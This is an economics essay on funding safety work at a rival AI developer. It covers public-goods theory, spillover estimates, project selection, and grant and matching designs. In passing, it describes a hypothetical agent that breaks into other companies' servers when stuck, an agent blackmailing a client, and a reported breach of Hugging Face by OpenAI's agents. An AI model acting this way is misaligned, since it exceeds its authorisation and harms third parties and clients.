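# Funding Another AI Developer's Safety Work When the Funder Captures Only Part of the Benefit

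## What is being funded, and what an efficient level of safety spending means

AI developers normally pay for their own safety work. They hire people to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and people to do alignment research, which means working out how to get a model to pursue what its makers intend. A rival developer or a government could also pay the salaries of extra evaluators at a company it does not own, or buy computing time for that company's alignment team. The funder would benefit because an accident at one AI company can hurt the others, and because other companies can adopt a good safety method. But much of the benefit would go to the company that did the work, to competitors that paid nothing, and to the public. How much safety work it makes sense for the funder to buy, and on what terms, is a problem in the economics of public goods.

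### One developer pays, another does the work

In a hypothetical case, two developers sell businesses AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. One developer, the funder, suspects that the other, the recipient, is about to ship an agent after a few weeks of testing. The funder pays for a dozen evaluation staff at the recipient for a year. They work in the recipient's offices on its unreleased model, and in the fourth month they discover that when the agent gets stuck, it breaks into other companies' servers to finish its task. The recipient retrains the agent before releasing it.

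The recipient avoids a recall and probably some lawsuits. The funder can run the tests on its own agent if the contract lets it see them, and it also avoids losing the customers that a scandal elsewhere in the industry might have driven away. Third parties are everyone else who gains or loses from the work, such as the companies whose servers stayed intact, other developers, users, and other countries. The spillover is the benefit to anyone other than the recipient. The captured spillover is the part the funder receives, which in this case is the tests and the avoided scandal.

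The main reason to fund safety work inside a rival, when plenty of independent researchers would take the money, is access to the rival's models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Outside researchers also often lack the computing power and funds to study training as closely as company staff can. An independent lab would probably have missed the break-ins in the fourth month because it would not have had the model.

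### Where safety money goes now

News searches up to early October 2026 found no case of one frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) paying for another's in-house safety work, though a private deal could exist. Publicly known funding goes elsewhere, though some of it is fairly close to this arrangement.

Companies already pay for safety research by independent people. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all supported the *AI Safety Fund*, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up with several philanthropies in October 2023 and which totals more than $10 million. Reviewers chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025). Another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight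 models, which anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). OpenAI has also pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that a British government institute created (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). In each case a developer pays for safety work that others may use, but the work isn't done at a rival developer, as it would be in the arrangement considered here.

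Some public money pays for safety work at an AI developer. Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero develops its own AI systems, including one meant to monitor other AI agents and put guardrails around them. It is an unusual developer because safety is its whole purpose, so the two governments have little reason to fear that their money will free up LawZero's own cash for a commercial product. A government that paid for evaluators at an ordinary AI company would have to worry about that.

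Outside evaluation is paid for differently. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, so the developer pays its own examiner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would like pooled or government money to take over in the long run, which would be much closer to outside funding of a developer's safety work. Third parties already fund some evaluators. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million philanthropic grant.

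OpenAI has also been working with Anthropic and Google on safety, a spokesperson said in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027. Even with a shared standard, each company may still pay for its own safety work. Similarly, the voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House on September 29 says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The same newsletter mentions a lawsuit that accuses four developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow their products' improvement. Fear of such suits may be one reason no developer has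 openly funded a rival's safety team, although that is a guess.

### Why a developer on its own spends too little

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A published method for training models to be honest fits well, because a second developer can adopt it without taking anything from the first. Avoiding a catastrophe fits even better, because nobody can sell the safety of a city's electricity grid to some residents and withhold it from their neighbours. Other safety work fits only in part. A developer can keep a set of tests secret, and evaluators who spend a week on one company's model cannot spend that week on another's.

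A developer that sets its own safety budget compares the cost of one more evaluator with what that evaluator is worth to the developer. It counts benefits to everyone else only to the extent that its managers care about them. It therefore stops hiring even though the next evaluator would still be well worth the money to the world as a whole.

Bengio and colleagues count this among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. They argue that developers have the least incentive to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. For example, when a system lets people make non-consensual intimate images, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments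 that see AI as a strategic matter can face the same trade-off when competing with other countries. Liability law could make developers pay for some of the harm, but it remains unclear whether existing law can do so for AI. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect too little investment in safety, but they hedge most of their claims with "may" and don't estimate the size of the shortfall.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a further problem with research. It notes that economists regularly find spillovers to be more common with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets, and that safety research is mostly intangible. Basic research also has large upfront fixed costs, which a developer cannot recover from rivals who later use the result. The paper concludes with a strong suspicion that the market supplies too little exploratory safety research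 and that public grants remain essential. This is an inference from research in general, and it applies less to routine work, such as testing one's own model for faults that would annoy customers, because a developer has good selfish reasons to do that work.

Some firms in the industry may spend enough on safety, or even too much, by some standards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each is trying to win customers from the others. The provider may invest too little, measured against either industry profit or the welfare of the whole market, because it does not capture all the surplus its safety work creates. Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's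 position, so the paper supports the usual concern that they spend too little. However, the result is theoretical and does not measure the shortfall at any real company.

### The efficiency condition

How much safety spending would be right, then? Suppose the recipient spends *s* on safety. Let *b*R(*s*) be what one more dollar of spending, on top of *s*, is worth to the recipient, and let *b*F(*s*) and *b*T(*s*) be what the same dollar is worth to the funder and to third parties. Spending is at the efficient level when

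*b*R(*s*) + *b*F(*s*) + *b*T(*s*) = 1.

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of one more dollar's worth of safety work, which is one dollar. The left-hand side is the marginal benefit, added up over everybody. If the sum is larger than one, the next dollar creates more value than it uses up, and somebody should spend it. If the sum is smaller than one, the last dollar created less value than it used up. Economists call this condition Samuelson's rule, after Paul Samuelson, who put the theory of public goods into mathematical form in 1954.

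A public good differs from a private one because its benefits are added up across people. A sandwich benefits only the person who eats it, so it is worth buying for a dollar if it is worth at least a dollar to that person. A better test for dangerous behaviour can benefit the recipient, the funder and the public at once, so it can be worth buying for a dollar even if it is worth only 20 cents to the recipient. Acting alone, the recipient counts only its own benefit and stops spending at *b*R(*s*) = 1, where the last dollar brings it a dollar of benefit.

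Samuelson's rule determines the efficient amount of safety spending but not who pays for it. By this standard, spending that amount is equally efficient whether the recipient or its government pays for all of it.

### A worked example: 20 and 100

The following invented numbers illustrate the gap, and later arguments use them too. Let *s* be the recipient's yearly safety spending in millions of dollars, and suppose the work is worth 100 × ln(*s*) million dollars in total, where ln is the natural logarithm. The recipient gets 20% of this value, the funder 30% and third parties 50%.

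The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. Every doubling of the budget adds the same value, about $69 million, whether the budget goes from 20 to 40 or from 100 to 200, while the second doubling costs five times as much as the first. That is a reasonable picture of work in which the obvious faults come to light early and the subtle ones take years. (The formula breaks down for budgets near zero, where the logarithm plunges below any limit, so it should only describe budgets of a million dollars or more.)

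The slope of 100 × ln(*s*) is 100/*s*, so that is what the next dollar is worth to everybody together. The recipient receives a fifth of it, 20/*s*. Deciding alone, it raises its budget until

20/*s* = 1, which gives *s* = 20.

Under Samuelson's rule all three shares count:

20/*s* + 30/*s* + 50/*s* = 100/*s* = 1, which gives *s* = 100.

The recipient left to itself spends $20 million, and the efficient level is $100 million.

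| Safety spending ($ million) | Next dollar's worth to the recipient | to the funder | to third parties | to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 20 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 40 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 100 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 200 | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

Once it has spent $20 million, the recipient has no reason to spend more, even though the next dollar would be worth five dollars to the world. Raising spending from $20 million to $100 million costs $80 million and creates about $161 million of value, a net gain of roughly $81 million. The recipient captures only a fifth of that value, about $32 million. If it paid the full $80 million itself, it would lose about $48 million, so appeals to its self-interest will not persuade it to spend that much.

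In practice, the shares are hard to measure and may change as spending rises. The funder's share is net of any losses, so it could shrink or turn negative if safer products helped the recipient take the funder's customers. The formula assumes that safety spending improves only safety, although some of it may also make models more capable.

### What the funder has to work out

In the second row of the table, where the budget is 20, the next dollar is worth $1.50 to the funder, so the funder would pay for that dollar in full if it could be sure the money would add to what the recipient already spends.

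How far the funder should try to raise safety spending depends on how the benefit is divided. If the funder and the recipient each care only about their own gain, the funder has no reason to push spending past the level that maximises their joint gain, leaving out third parties. In the example, half the value goes to third parties, so the two will settle on a level below 100. A government can aim higher than a rival company if many of the people who benefit are its own citizens.

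The other question is which terms will get the recipient to that level. In this example, the recipient's baseline, the amount it would spend on safety without the funder's money, is 20. Suppose the funder gives it 10 and the recipient cuts its own safety budget to 10. Total safety spending is still 20, and the recipient can spend the 10 it saved on something else, such as sales. This is displacement, in which the funder's money replaces spending the recipient would have made anyway. A funder can try to prevent it by paying a fixed fraction, called the matching rate, of whatever the recipient spends on safety, so that the recipient gets more only if it spends more of its own money.

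## Estimating what the funder gains, and choosing projects by it

A funder with $10 million to spend at a rival needs to know roughly what it will get back. In the earlier example it received 30% of the value of all safety work, but the share varies much more across real projects. A new way of testing agents could be worth more to the funder than to the company that developed it, while a safeguard on the rival's best-selling product could draw customers away from the funder. The funder therefore has to estimate its captured spillover for each project separately. It also has to decide how much to rely on that estimate, because a funder that ranks projects only by its own gain can easily pay for the wrong ones.

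### What a rival's safety is worth to the funder

Some accidents would hurt the funder no matter which company caused them. If the recipient's model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the funder's staff and customers could be among the victims. To value a project that makes this less likely, the funder can multiply the fall in probability by what the accident would cost it. If a project lowers the probability by one in 10,000 and the accident would cost the funder $20 billion (both numbers are invented), the lower risk is worth $2 million to the funder. But a company can't lose more than its entire value, however many people die, so this calculation leaves out most of the harm from the worst accidents.

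The funder can also reuse what the recipient learns. A test for whether an agent breaks into other companies' servers probably works on any agent, so the funder saves the cost of inventing it. A filter tuned to the quirks of the recipient's model is worth much less to anyone else.

The funder may also gain information about the rival. Evaluators who work on an unreleased model discover what it can do, and if some of that information reaches the funder, the funder can prepare for dangers before they arrive. If the funder learns that the rival is further from a release than it feared, it has less reason to rush its own.

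It is harder to say how much the funder gains when the industry avoids a scandal, but there is some evidence from other industries.

The funder must subtract from these gains the profit on customers it loses, because some businesses that buy AI agents will choose the supplier with the better safety record.

Suppose a project brings the funder $1 million through lower disaster risk, $5 million in reusable methods, $2 million in protected reputation and $1 million in information, but costs it $4 million in lost profit. Its captured spillover is 1 + 5 + 2 + 1 − 4 = $5 million. A real funder would have to avoid counting the same accident under both disaster risk and reputation.

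### When one company's accident hurts the others

A safety failure at one AI developer arguably damages its rivals, whereas an ordinary product failure helps them. If a chatbot can't solve a client's problem, a competitor can easily show that its own chatbot can, and win the client. But if an AI agent blackmails a client, a competitor will have trouble proving that its own agent never would, because such failures are rare and a clean record is weak evidence. The client may decide to do without AI agents, and politicians may react with rules that bind every developer, including the careful ones.

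The nuclear industry seems to have suffered in this way. In March 1979 a reactor failed at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant owned by a single company. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, note that other plans for nuclear plants then fell through and safety rules became tighter. Investors apparently expected the damage to spread. According to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, earlier research had found that electricity companies' share prices fell further after Three Mile Island the more nuclear capacity they had, but found no such pattern after Chernobyl. Perhaps American investors thought they could learn little about American reactors from a Soviet one, though this is a guess. If so, the funder should worry most about accidents at companies that the public regards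 as similar to itself.

Nuclear operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident by regulating themselves, and *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees) treats this as a surprising success. Companies that do this presumably think other companies' safety affects their own interests.

However, the accident did not cause all of the industry's troubles. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island, when nuclear power already faced serious economic problems. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because most American households in 1979 could not switch to another electricity company, so a utility with a spotless record had no customers to gain from the disaster. An AI developer can gain customers from a competitor that has an accident, and this could offset much of the harm to its own reputation.

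The chemical industry may be a better comparison, since chemical companies do compete for customers. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one American chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry formed a body to regulate itself. So a funder will probably gain more from preventing a rival's scandal when the public is already nervous about AI. It may gain less if the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch works as the chemical one did.

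Some safety work can leave the funder worse off. For example, a model that refuses harmless requests irritates customers, who can compare it with a rival's model in a few minutes. If the funder pays the recipient to fix that fault, the funder can expect to lose customers and get almost nothing in return.

### Research, safeguards and evaluators

Basic research, such as work on how to detect that a model is deceiving its users, has the largest spillovers if the recipient publishes it, and most of the benefit goes to third parties. The recipient gains little advantage over the funder from a method they both have, so the funder need not fear losing customers to it. But the benefit may take years to arrive or never arrive, and a funder that discounts future benefits heavily will give it little weight.

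A safeguard for one product is close to the opposite case. A recipient that stops its shopping agent from overspending gets fewer complaints and better sales, while the funder gets perhaps a slightly better reputation for shopping agents in general. If the funder also sells a shopping agent, it could lose more than it gains. One exception is a safeguard that keeps terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon. It also applies to one product, but nearly all its value goes to people who don't use the product.

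When a funder pays for evaluation capacity, the recipient's evaluators develop tests that the funder might reuse, and their findings provide information that the other two kinds of work rarely do. But the findings could also raise or lower the funder's sales, and it is hard to predict which. A clean report makes the recipient more attractive to customers, while a bad one may delay the recipient's release, which helps the funder in the short run. A funder could be tempted to pay for evaluators in the hope of bad reports, and a sensible recipient would suspect this.

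### Private and social returns to ordinary research

Nobody has good numbers for how much of the value of AI safety work spills over, but there are decent numbers for research and development (R&D) in general. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that the return to society on American companies' R&D was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) updated that work with more companies and 14 more years of data, and put the ratio at about four to one.

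When one company does more research, others can learn from it but may also lose sales to it. These effects usually occur together, and both studies had to separate them. Lucking and colleagues used data on 1,985 listed American companies up to 2015. They treated two companies as technologically close if they held patents in the same fields, and as close in the market if they sold in the same industries. For each company, they added up the other companies' accumulated research spending twice, giving more weight to technologically close companies in the first total and to competitors in the second. A company that becomes more valuable when the first total rises is presumably learning from others, while one that becomes less valuable when the second rises is presumably losing customers.

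A 10% rise in research by technologically close companies was associated with a rise of roughly 3% in a company's market value relative to its physical assets, while a 10% rise in research by competitors was associated with a fall of a little under 1%.

Correlations like these can mislead, because a boom in a technology could both raise the value of the companies that use it and lead them to do more research. To get around this, the economists looked at research that companies did because state or federal tax credits had made it cheaper. The estimated harm from competitors' research stayed about the same, but the estimated benefit from research by technologically close companies fell by two-thirds.

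By their final estimate, an extra dollar of accumulated research raises the output of the company that did it by 13.6 cents a year and the output of the whole economy by 57.7 cents. The 2013 figures were 20.7 and 55.0 cents. About three-quarters of the 13.6 cents comes from sales that the company takes from competitors.

That should worry a funder that is also a competitor. Frontier developers build similar models and sell them to similar customers, so they are close in both technology and market, and the two effects oppose each other. We can roughly calculate which is stronger. For the typical company in the study, the total for technologically close research was 2.6 times as large as the total for competitors' research. If a perfect twin, equally close in both ways, does enough research to raise the first total by 1%, it therefore raises the second by 2.6%. In the simple correlations, the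 first rise adds 0.324% to the company's value and the second takes away 0.086 × 2.6 = 0.22%, so the twin's research is a net benefit. With the tax-credit method, the gain is only 0.102% and the loss is still 0.22%, so the twin's research is a net loss. The evidence doesn't settle whether a company gains or loses when its closest rival does more ordinary research.

Safety research could be better for rivals than ordinary research, since it wins fewer customers and prevents accidents that would hurt everyone. The studies can't confirm this. They measure output by sales, so preventing a disaster adds nothing to the social return. Most of the companies are manufacturers, and the studies trace learning through patents, which are a poor record of how AI developers learn about safety from one another. The return calculation also assumes for simplicity that all companies are the same size and equally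 connected. The 57.7 cents is a total for the whole economy, so a single funder's share can't be worked out from it. The studies do support a general expectation that a project's spillovers will be larger than the recipient's own gain, and some doubt about whether a direct rival's share of them is positive.

Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller companies' research has lower social returns, because these companies work in technological niches. A funder might similarly expect lower social returns from the work of a recipient whose AI systems are very unlike everyone else's.

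### What a government counts

A government has no customers to lose and counts benefits to all its residents as its own gain, so it will usually capture much more of the spillover than a company would, at least for work that prevents large disasters.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate what such work is worth to the United States if the government counts only Americans. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since there are fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. When the Department of Transportation assesses safety rules, the lowest value it puts on saving a life is $7 million. That makes the reduction worth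 $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7% a year. Shulman and Thornley think a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters could reduce the risk by that much for less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion.

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the United States could ignore roughly 96% of the lives saved and still come out ahead. But a country with a tenth of the American population would gain only about $65 billion from the same package, even if it valued its citizens' lives as highly, so it would be foolish to pay the $400 billion by itself.

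If lowering the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States, a $10 million project is worth funding when it lowers that probability by at least about one in 65 million. A company worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in the catastrophe would need a reduction of at least one in 100,000, so the government has reason to fund many projects that the company would reject.

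Nobody can measure a change of one in 65 million. Even the figure of 0.1 percentage points for the whole package is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible for a package costing hundreds of billions, but it's very hard to make the same kind of judgement about a dozen evaluators at one company.

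In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses similar values of life to estimate how much of its income a society should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. He gives no weight to future generations. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over about a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%.

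But in 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, spending nothing would be best. So a government can't justify funding a safety project by the value of its citizens' lives alone. It also needs some reason to think the project will work.

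Jones's model treats those who pay and those who benefit as one group, so it leaves out the problem of a government that pays while other countries benefit. He does say that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no say in them, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

How much of the benefit a government captures depends partly on whose welfare it chooses to count. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for counting foreigners' lives too, and they note that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the cost of carbon emissions. A government that did this for AI would treat third parties abroad almost as its own citizens.

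### Five projects

Suppose the funder has its estimates and must choose between five projects at the recipient, each costing $10 million. The numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Project | Worth to the recipient | to the funder | to third parties | to everybody | Net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 18 | 25 | 15 |
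| D | 1 | 10.5 | 0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 2 | 9 | −4 | 7 | −3 |

Project A could be testing for faults that would lead to expensive recalls. Project B is a new set of tests for agents, and its figure of 5 for the funder comes from the earlier calculation. In project C the recipient would develop and publish a method for detecting deception. In project D it would run the funder's private tests on its own model and show the results to the funder alone. Project E is a joint system that spots fraudsters and bans them from both companies' products. Many of them then move to smaller developers with weaker defences and do more damage there.

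A naive funder ranks the projects by their value to itself and pays the full cost of the top three, D, E and A. The recipient would have paid for A anyway, because A costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to it, so funding A only transfers $10 million to the recipient. D adds $1.5 million and E takes away $3 million, so the funder has spent $30 million to make the world $1.5 million worse off. The funder itself ends up $10.5 million worse off, because it gets $10.5 million from D and $9 million from E, and would have had the $6 million from A in any case.

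A smarter funder asks the recipient to pay as much as each project is worth to the recipient, and pays the rest if the project is worth more than that to the funder. It pays nothing toward A. It pays $4 million toward B for a benefit of $5 million, $9 million toward D for $10.5 million, and $8 million toward E for $9 million. C doesn't happen, because it would need $7 million from the funder and is worth only $4 million to it. This funder gains $3.5 million. B, D and E together also add 5 + 1.5 − 3 = $3.5 million for the world as a whole. The two totals match because B's benefit to third parties happens to cancel the harm from E.

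Topping up gives the best result for the funder and recipient together, since B, D and E are exactly the projects that cost less than their combined value to the two. This assumes that the recipient honestly reports what each project is worth to it, though it has good reason to understate the figure. The efficient choice is to add B, C and D and let A happen without funding. That adds 5 + 15 + 1.5 = $21.5 million, about six times as much.

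The first funder's money for A is pure displacement. The funder could have avoided this by finding out what the recipient would do without the money. The $10 million would have covered the missing $7 million for C, with $3 million left over.

Missing C is the most expensive mistake, accounting for $15 million of the $18 million gap between topping up and the efficient choice. The two companies have good reason to skip C, since it would lose them $3 million between them. It will go ahead only if someone else contributes at least that much, either by sharing the cost or by paying for a licence to use the method. A government might be able to fund C without help. If a sixth of the benefit to third parties goes to its own residents, C is worth 4 + 3 = $7 million to the government, which is just enough to justify the cost.

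Project E is the mistake most easily taken for a success, because both companies have less fraud and a report on the project would probably mention only that. The harm falls on other developers and their users, so a funder that looks only at the two companies will never find it. A government, by contrast, would reject E if more than a quarter of the harm fell on its own residents.

### When the funder's own gain is a good enough guide

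These mistakes are so large because the funder's share of the spillover varies so much between the projects. The funder gets all of the spillover from D but less than a fifth of the spillover from C. If it got the same share from every project, ranking projects by captured spillover would give the same order as ranking them by total spillover.

It would then still fund too little, but it would not fund anything wasteful. Let *R* be what a project is worth to the recipient, *S* the spillover and *k* the funder's share of the spillover, which lies between 0 and 1. For a project that costs 10 and that the recipient won't do alone, the funder tops up when

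*R* + *kS* ≥ 10.

The project is worth doing for the world when *R* + *S* ≥ 10. When the spillover is positive, *kS* is at most *S*, so any project that passes the funder's test also passes the world's. Project E can't arise, because a fixed share of a positive spillover leaves a positive benefit for everyone else.

Suppose the five projects had the same total spillovers as before (16, 9, 22, 10.5 and 5), but the funder got a third of each. For C, *R* + *kS* would be 3 + 7.3 = 10.3, so the funder would top it up. B would fall just short at 6 + 3 = 9, and D and E would fall far short. The funder would add only C, but that would create $15 million of the possible $21.5 million, up from $3.5 million with uneven shares.

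The funder's share of the benefit probably varies least among projects of the same kind with the same publication rules. Ten proposals for published agent tests are likely to divide their benefits in similar ways, so the funder can choose the ones it gains most from without giving up much total benefit. Comparing a published test with a private one by the funder's gain is likely to mislead, because the funder's share may differ between them.

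The funder's share of the spillover may differ greatly between recipients, even if they do the same work, because its net gain depends on both how close the recipient is technologically and how much the two compete. In the data of Lucking and colleagues, the correlation between research by a company's technological neighbours and research by its competitors was only 0.43. Differences between recipients are probably smaller among frontier developers, which resemble one another more than the manufacturers in the study do.

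A funder can check whether its own gain is a good guide for choosing projects by estimating what each of 20 or 30 past projects and proposals was worth to itself. It can then ask people who haven't seen those figures to estimate the benefit to everyone else, using evidence such as how many other developers adopted a test. If the two rankings are similar, the funder can keep choosing by its own gain. Spearman's rank correlation measures the similarity, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For the five projects above, the correlation between captured and total spillover is −0.5, a very poor match. But five projects are too few for a real test, because two unrelated rankings of five things will have a correlation of 0.5 or higher more than a fifth of the time by chance.

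The correlation can also look acceptable when the list contains one disastrous mistake. The funder should therefore separately check the projects it rejected that outsiders rate highly and the projects it likes that outsiders think do harm. If it has time to check only one group, it should probably choose the rejected projects, since in the example the loss from missing C was five times the loss from funding E.

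## Choosing how to pay: grants, matching and payment for a stated level

After choosing a project, the funder has to decide how to pay for it. Depending on the terms, the same $10 million can double the recipient's safety spending or leave it unchanged.

The earlier example shows this. A safety budget of *s* million dollars creates 100 × ln(*s*) million dollars of value, of which the recipient gets 20%, the funder 30% and third parties 50%. Without outside funding, the recipient spends $20 million, and the efficient level is $100 million. Suppose each company cares only about its own gain, both know these numbers, and the funder states its terms before the recipient sets its budget.

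An unconditional grant then leaves spending at 20. If the funder matches the recipient's spending from the first dollar, spending rises to 30. If it matches only what the recipient spends above 20, spending rises to 40. If it pays a lump sum on condition that the recipient's spending reaches a stated level, spending can rise to 50. No terms that suit both companies raise spending to 100.

### An unconditional grant

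A $10 million grant displaces the recipient's own spending. If the recipient kept contributing $20 million, the total would be $30 million, and the last dollar would be worth only 20/30, or 67 cents, to it. The recipient therefore cuts its contribution to $10 million, which leaves total spending at $20 million, the same as without the grant.

Earmarking the money doesn't help much. Oates (1982), in *The New Federalism*, gives the example of someone who receives $100 a month to spend on food. That person can use the gift for food they would have bought anyway, and spend their own $100 on whatever they like. Oates thought most earmarked federal grants to American states and cities worked like plain cash for this reason.

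He allowed an exception for a grant larger than everything the recipient would have spent on that purpose. In the example, a $30 million grant for safety alone would raise safety spending from $20 million to $30 million, because the recipient has only $20 million of its own money to withdraw. But the increase is worth only 30 × ln(30/20) = $12.2 million to the funder, so it won't offer the grant.

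A funder with a much larger share of the benefit might pay for everything. With this benefit curve, doing so is better for the funder than paying nothing once its share is more than about 2.7 times the recipient's. Here that means a share above 54%, which a government might have but a rival company almost certainly wouldn't.

### The neutrality theorem

Under a more general result, the neutrality theorem, moving money between people who all contribute to a public good does not change the total they provide, within limits. Warr proved the theorem in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it in 1986 in *On the private provision of public goods*.

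For example, two developers might each have $60 million to divide between a shared set of safety tests and their other projects. Each gives until the money it has left equals the total spent on the tests, which is what a developer does if it puts equal weight on the logarithms of the two amounts. Each gives $20 million, so the tests get $40 million and each developer has $40 million left.

If $10 million moves from one developer to the other, the poorer developer has $50 million and gives $10 million, while the richer one has $70 million and gives $30 million. The tests still get $40 million, and each developer still has $40 million left.

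The result holds in general because the total amount of testing a developer wants depends only on its own money plus whatever the other gives, which is the most testing it could have. Before the transfer, that sum was 60 + 20 = 80 for both. Afterwards it is 50 + 30 for one and 70 + 10 for the other, which is still 80. Both therefore want the same total as before and keep the same amount for themselves.

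Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that for a transfer to leave total contributions unchanged, it must involve only contributors, and all of them must still be contributing afterwards. A $30 million transfer in the example fails the second condition. The poorer developer stops giving and the richer one gives $45 million, so the total rises from $40 million to $45 million.

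The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover a funder that wasn't already paying for the recipient's safety work, because its money makes the recipient richer, and a richer recipient may want more safety. The grant in the main example fails because the recipient is a profit-seeking company that can already fund every safety project it finds worthwhile. A non-profit, or a start-up that can't raise enough money, would probably spend part of the grant on extra safety work.

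*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) notes that neutrality also fails when people get satisfaction from their own giving. A developer whose managers want to say they personally paid for a large safety team will be slower to withdraw its own money. The theorem also assumes that contributors know one another's circumstances. Barbieri and Malueg note that economists understand this case well but know less about what happens when contributors lack that information. So a grant won't always be useless, but a funder should have some reason to expect it to help before paying.

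### Matching from the first dollar

Matching works better because it makes safety cheaper for the recipient. If the funder pays a share *m* of the recipient's whole safety budget, another dollar of safety work costs the recipient only 1 − *m* dollars. The recipient raises its budget until

20/*s* = 1 − *m*, which gives *s* = 20/(1 − *m*).

The recipient's part of the bill is (1 − *m*)*s*, which always comes to 20, and the funder pays the remaining *s* − 20. (This convenient result depends on the logarithm.) So the funder chooses the level of spending that maximises

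30 × ln(*s*) − (*s* − 20).

This is highest where 30/*s* = 1, so *s* = 30. The funder sets a rate of one third and pays $10 million.

The funder would gain nothing by raising that rate, though it looks low. At a budget of $30 million, the next dollar of safety work is worth a full dollar to the funder, which pays only 33 cents of it. But to get that dollar spent, the funder has to offer a slightly higher rate on all $30 million, which costs it another 67 cents. Most of the extra 67 cents is wasted for the funder, because the recipient would have spent the first $20 million anyway. An employer that pays all its staff the same wage has a similar problem, since attracting one more worker means raising everyone's pay.

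If the funder ignored this and paid a share equal to what the next dollar is worth to it, it could end up worse off than if it had paid nothing. At a rate of 60%, spending would reach $50 million, where the next dollar is worth 60 cents to the funder. But the funder would pay $30 million for a benefit of 30 × ln(50/20) = $27.5 million, a net loss of $2.5 million.

### Matching above the baseline

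The obvious improvement is to match only what the recipient spends above its baseline of 20. An extra dollar costs the recipient the same as before, so it still chooses *s* = 20/(1 − *m*). But the funder now pays only *m*(*s* − 20). Since *m* = 1 − 20/*s*, its bill is

(1 − 20/*s*)(*s* − 20) = *s* − 40 + 400/*s*.

The funder subtracts this from its benefit of 30 × ln(*s*) and looks for the level where the difference stops growing:

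30/*s* − 1 + 400/*s*² = 0, or *s*² − 30*s* − 400 = 0, which gives *s* = 40.

At a rate of one half, the funder again pays $10 million, but safety spending rises by $20 million instead of $10 million.

The funder still sets its rate below its own marginal benefit, which is 75 cents per dollar at this level of spending. Another dollar of spending would cost it 50 cents directly, plus 25 cents because the higher rate needed to bring about that spending would also apply to the $20 million it already matches. All of this assumes the funder knows the baseline, which the recipient has good reason to understate.

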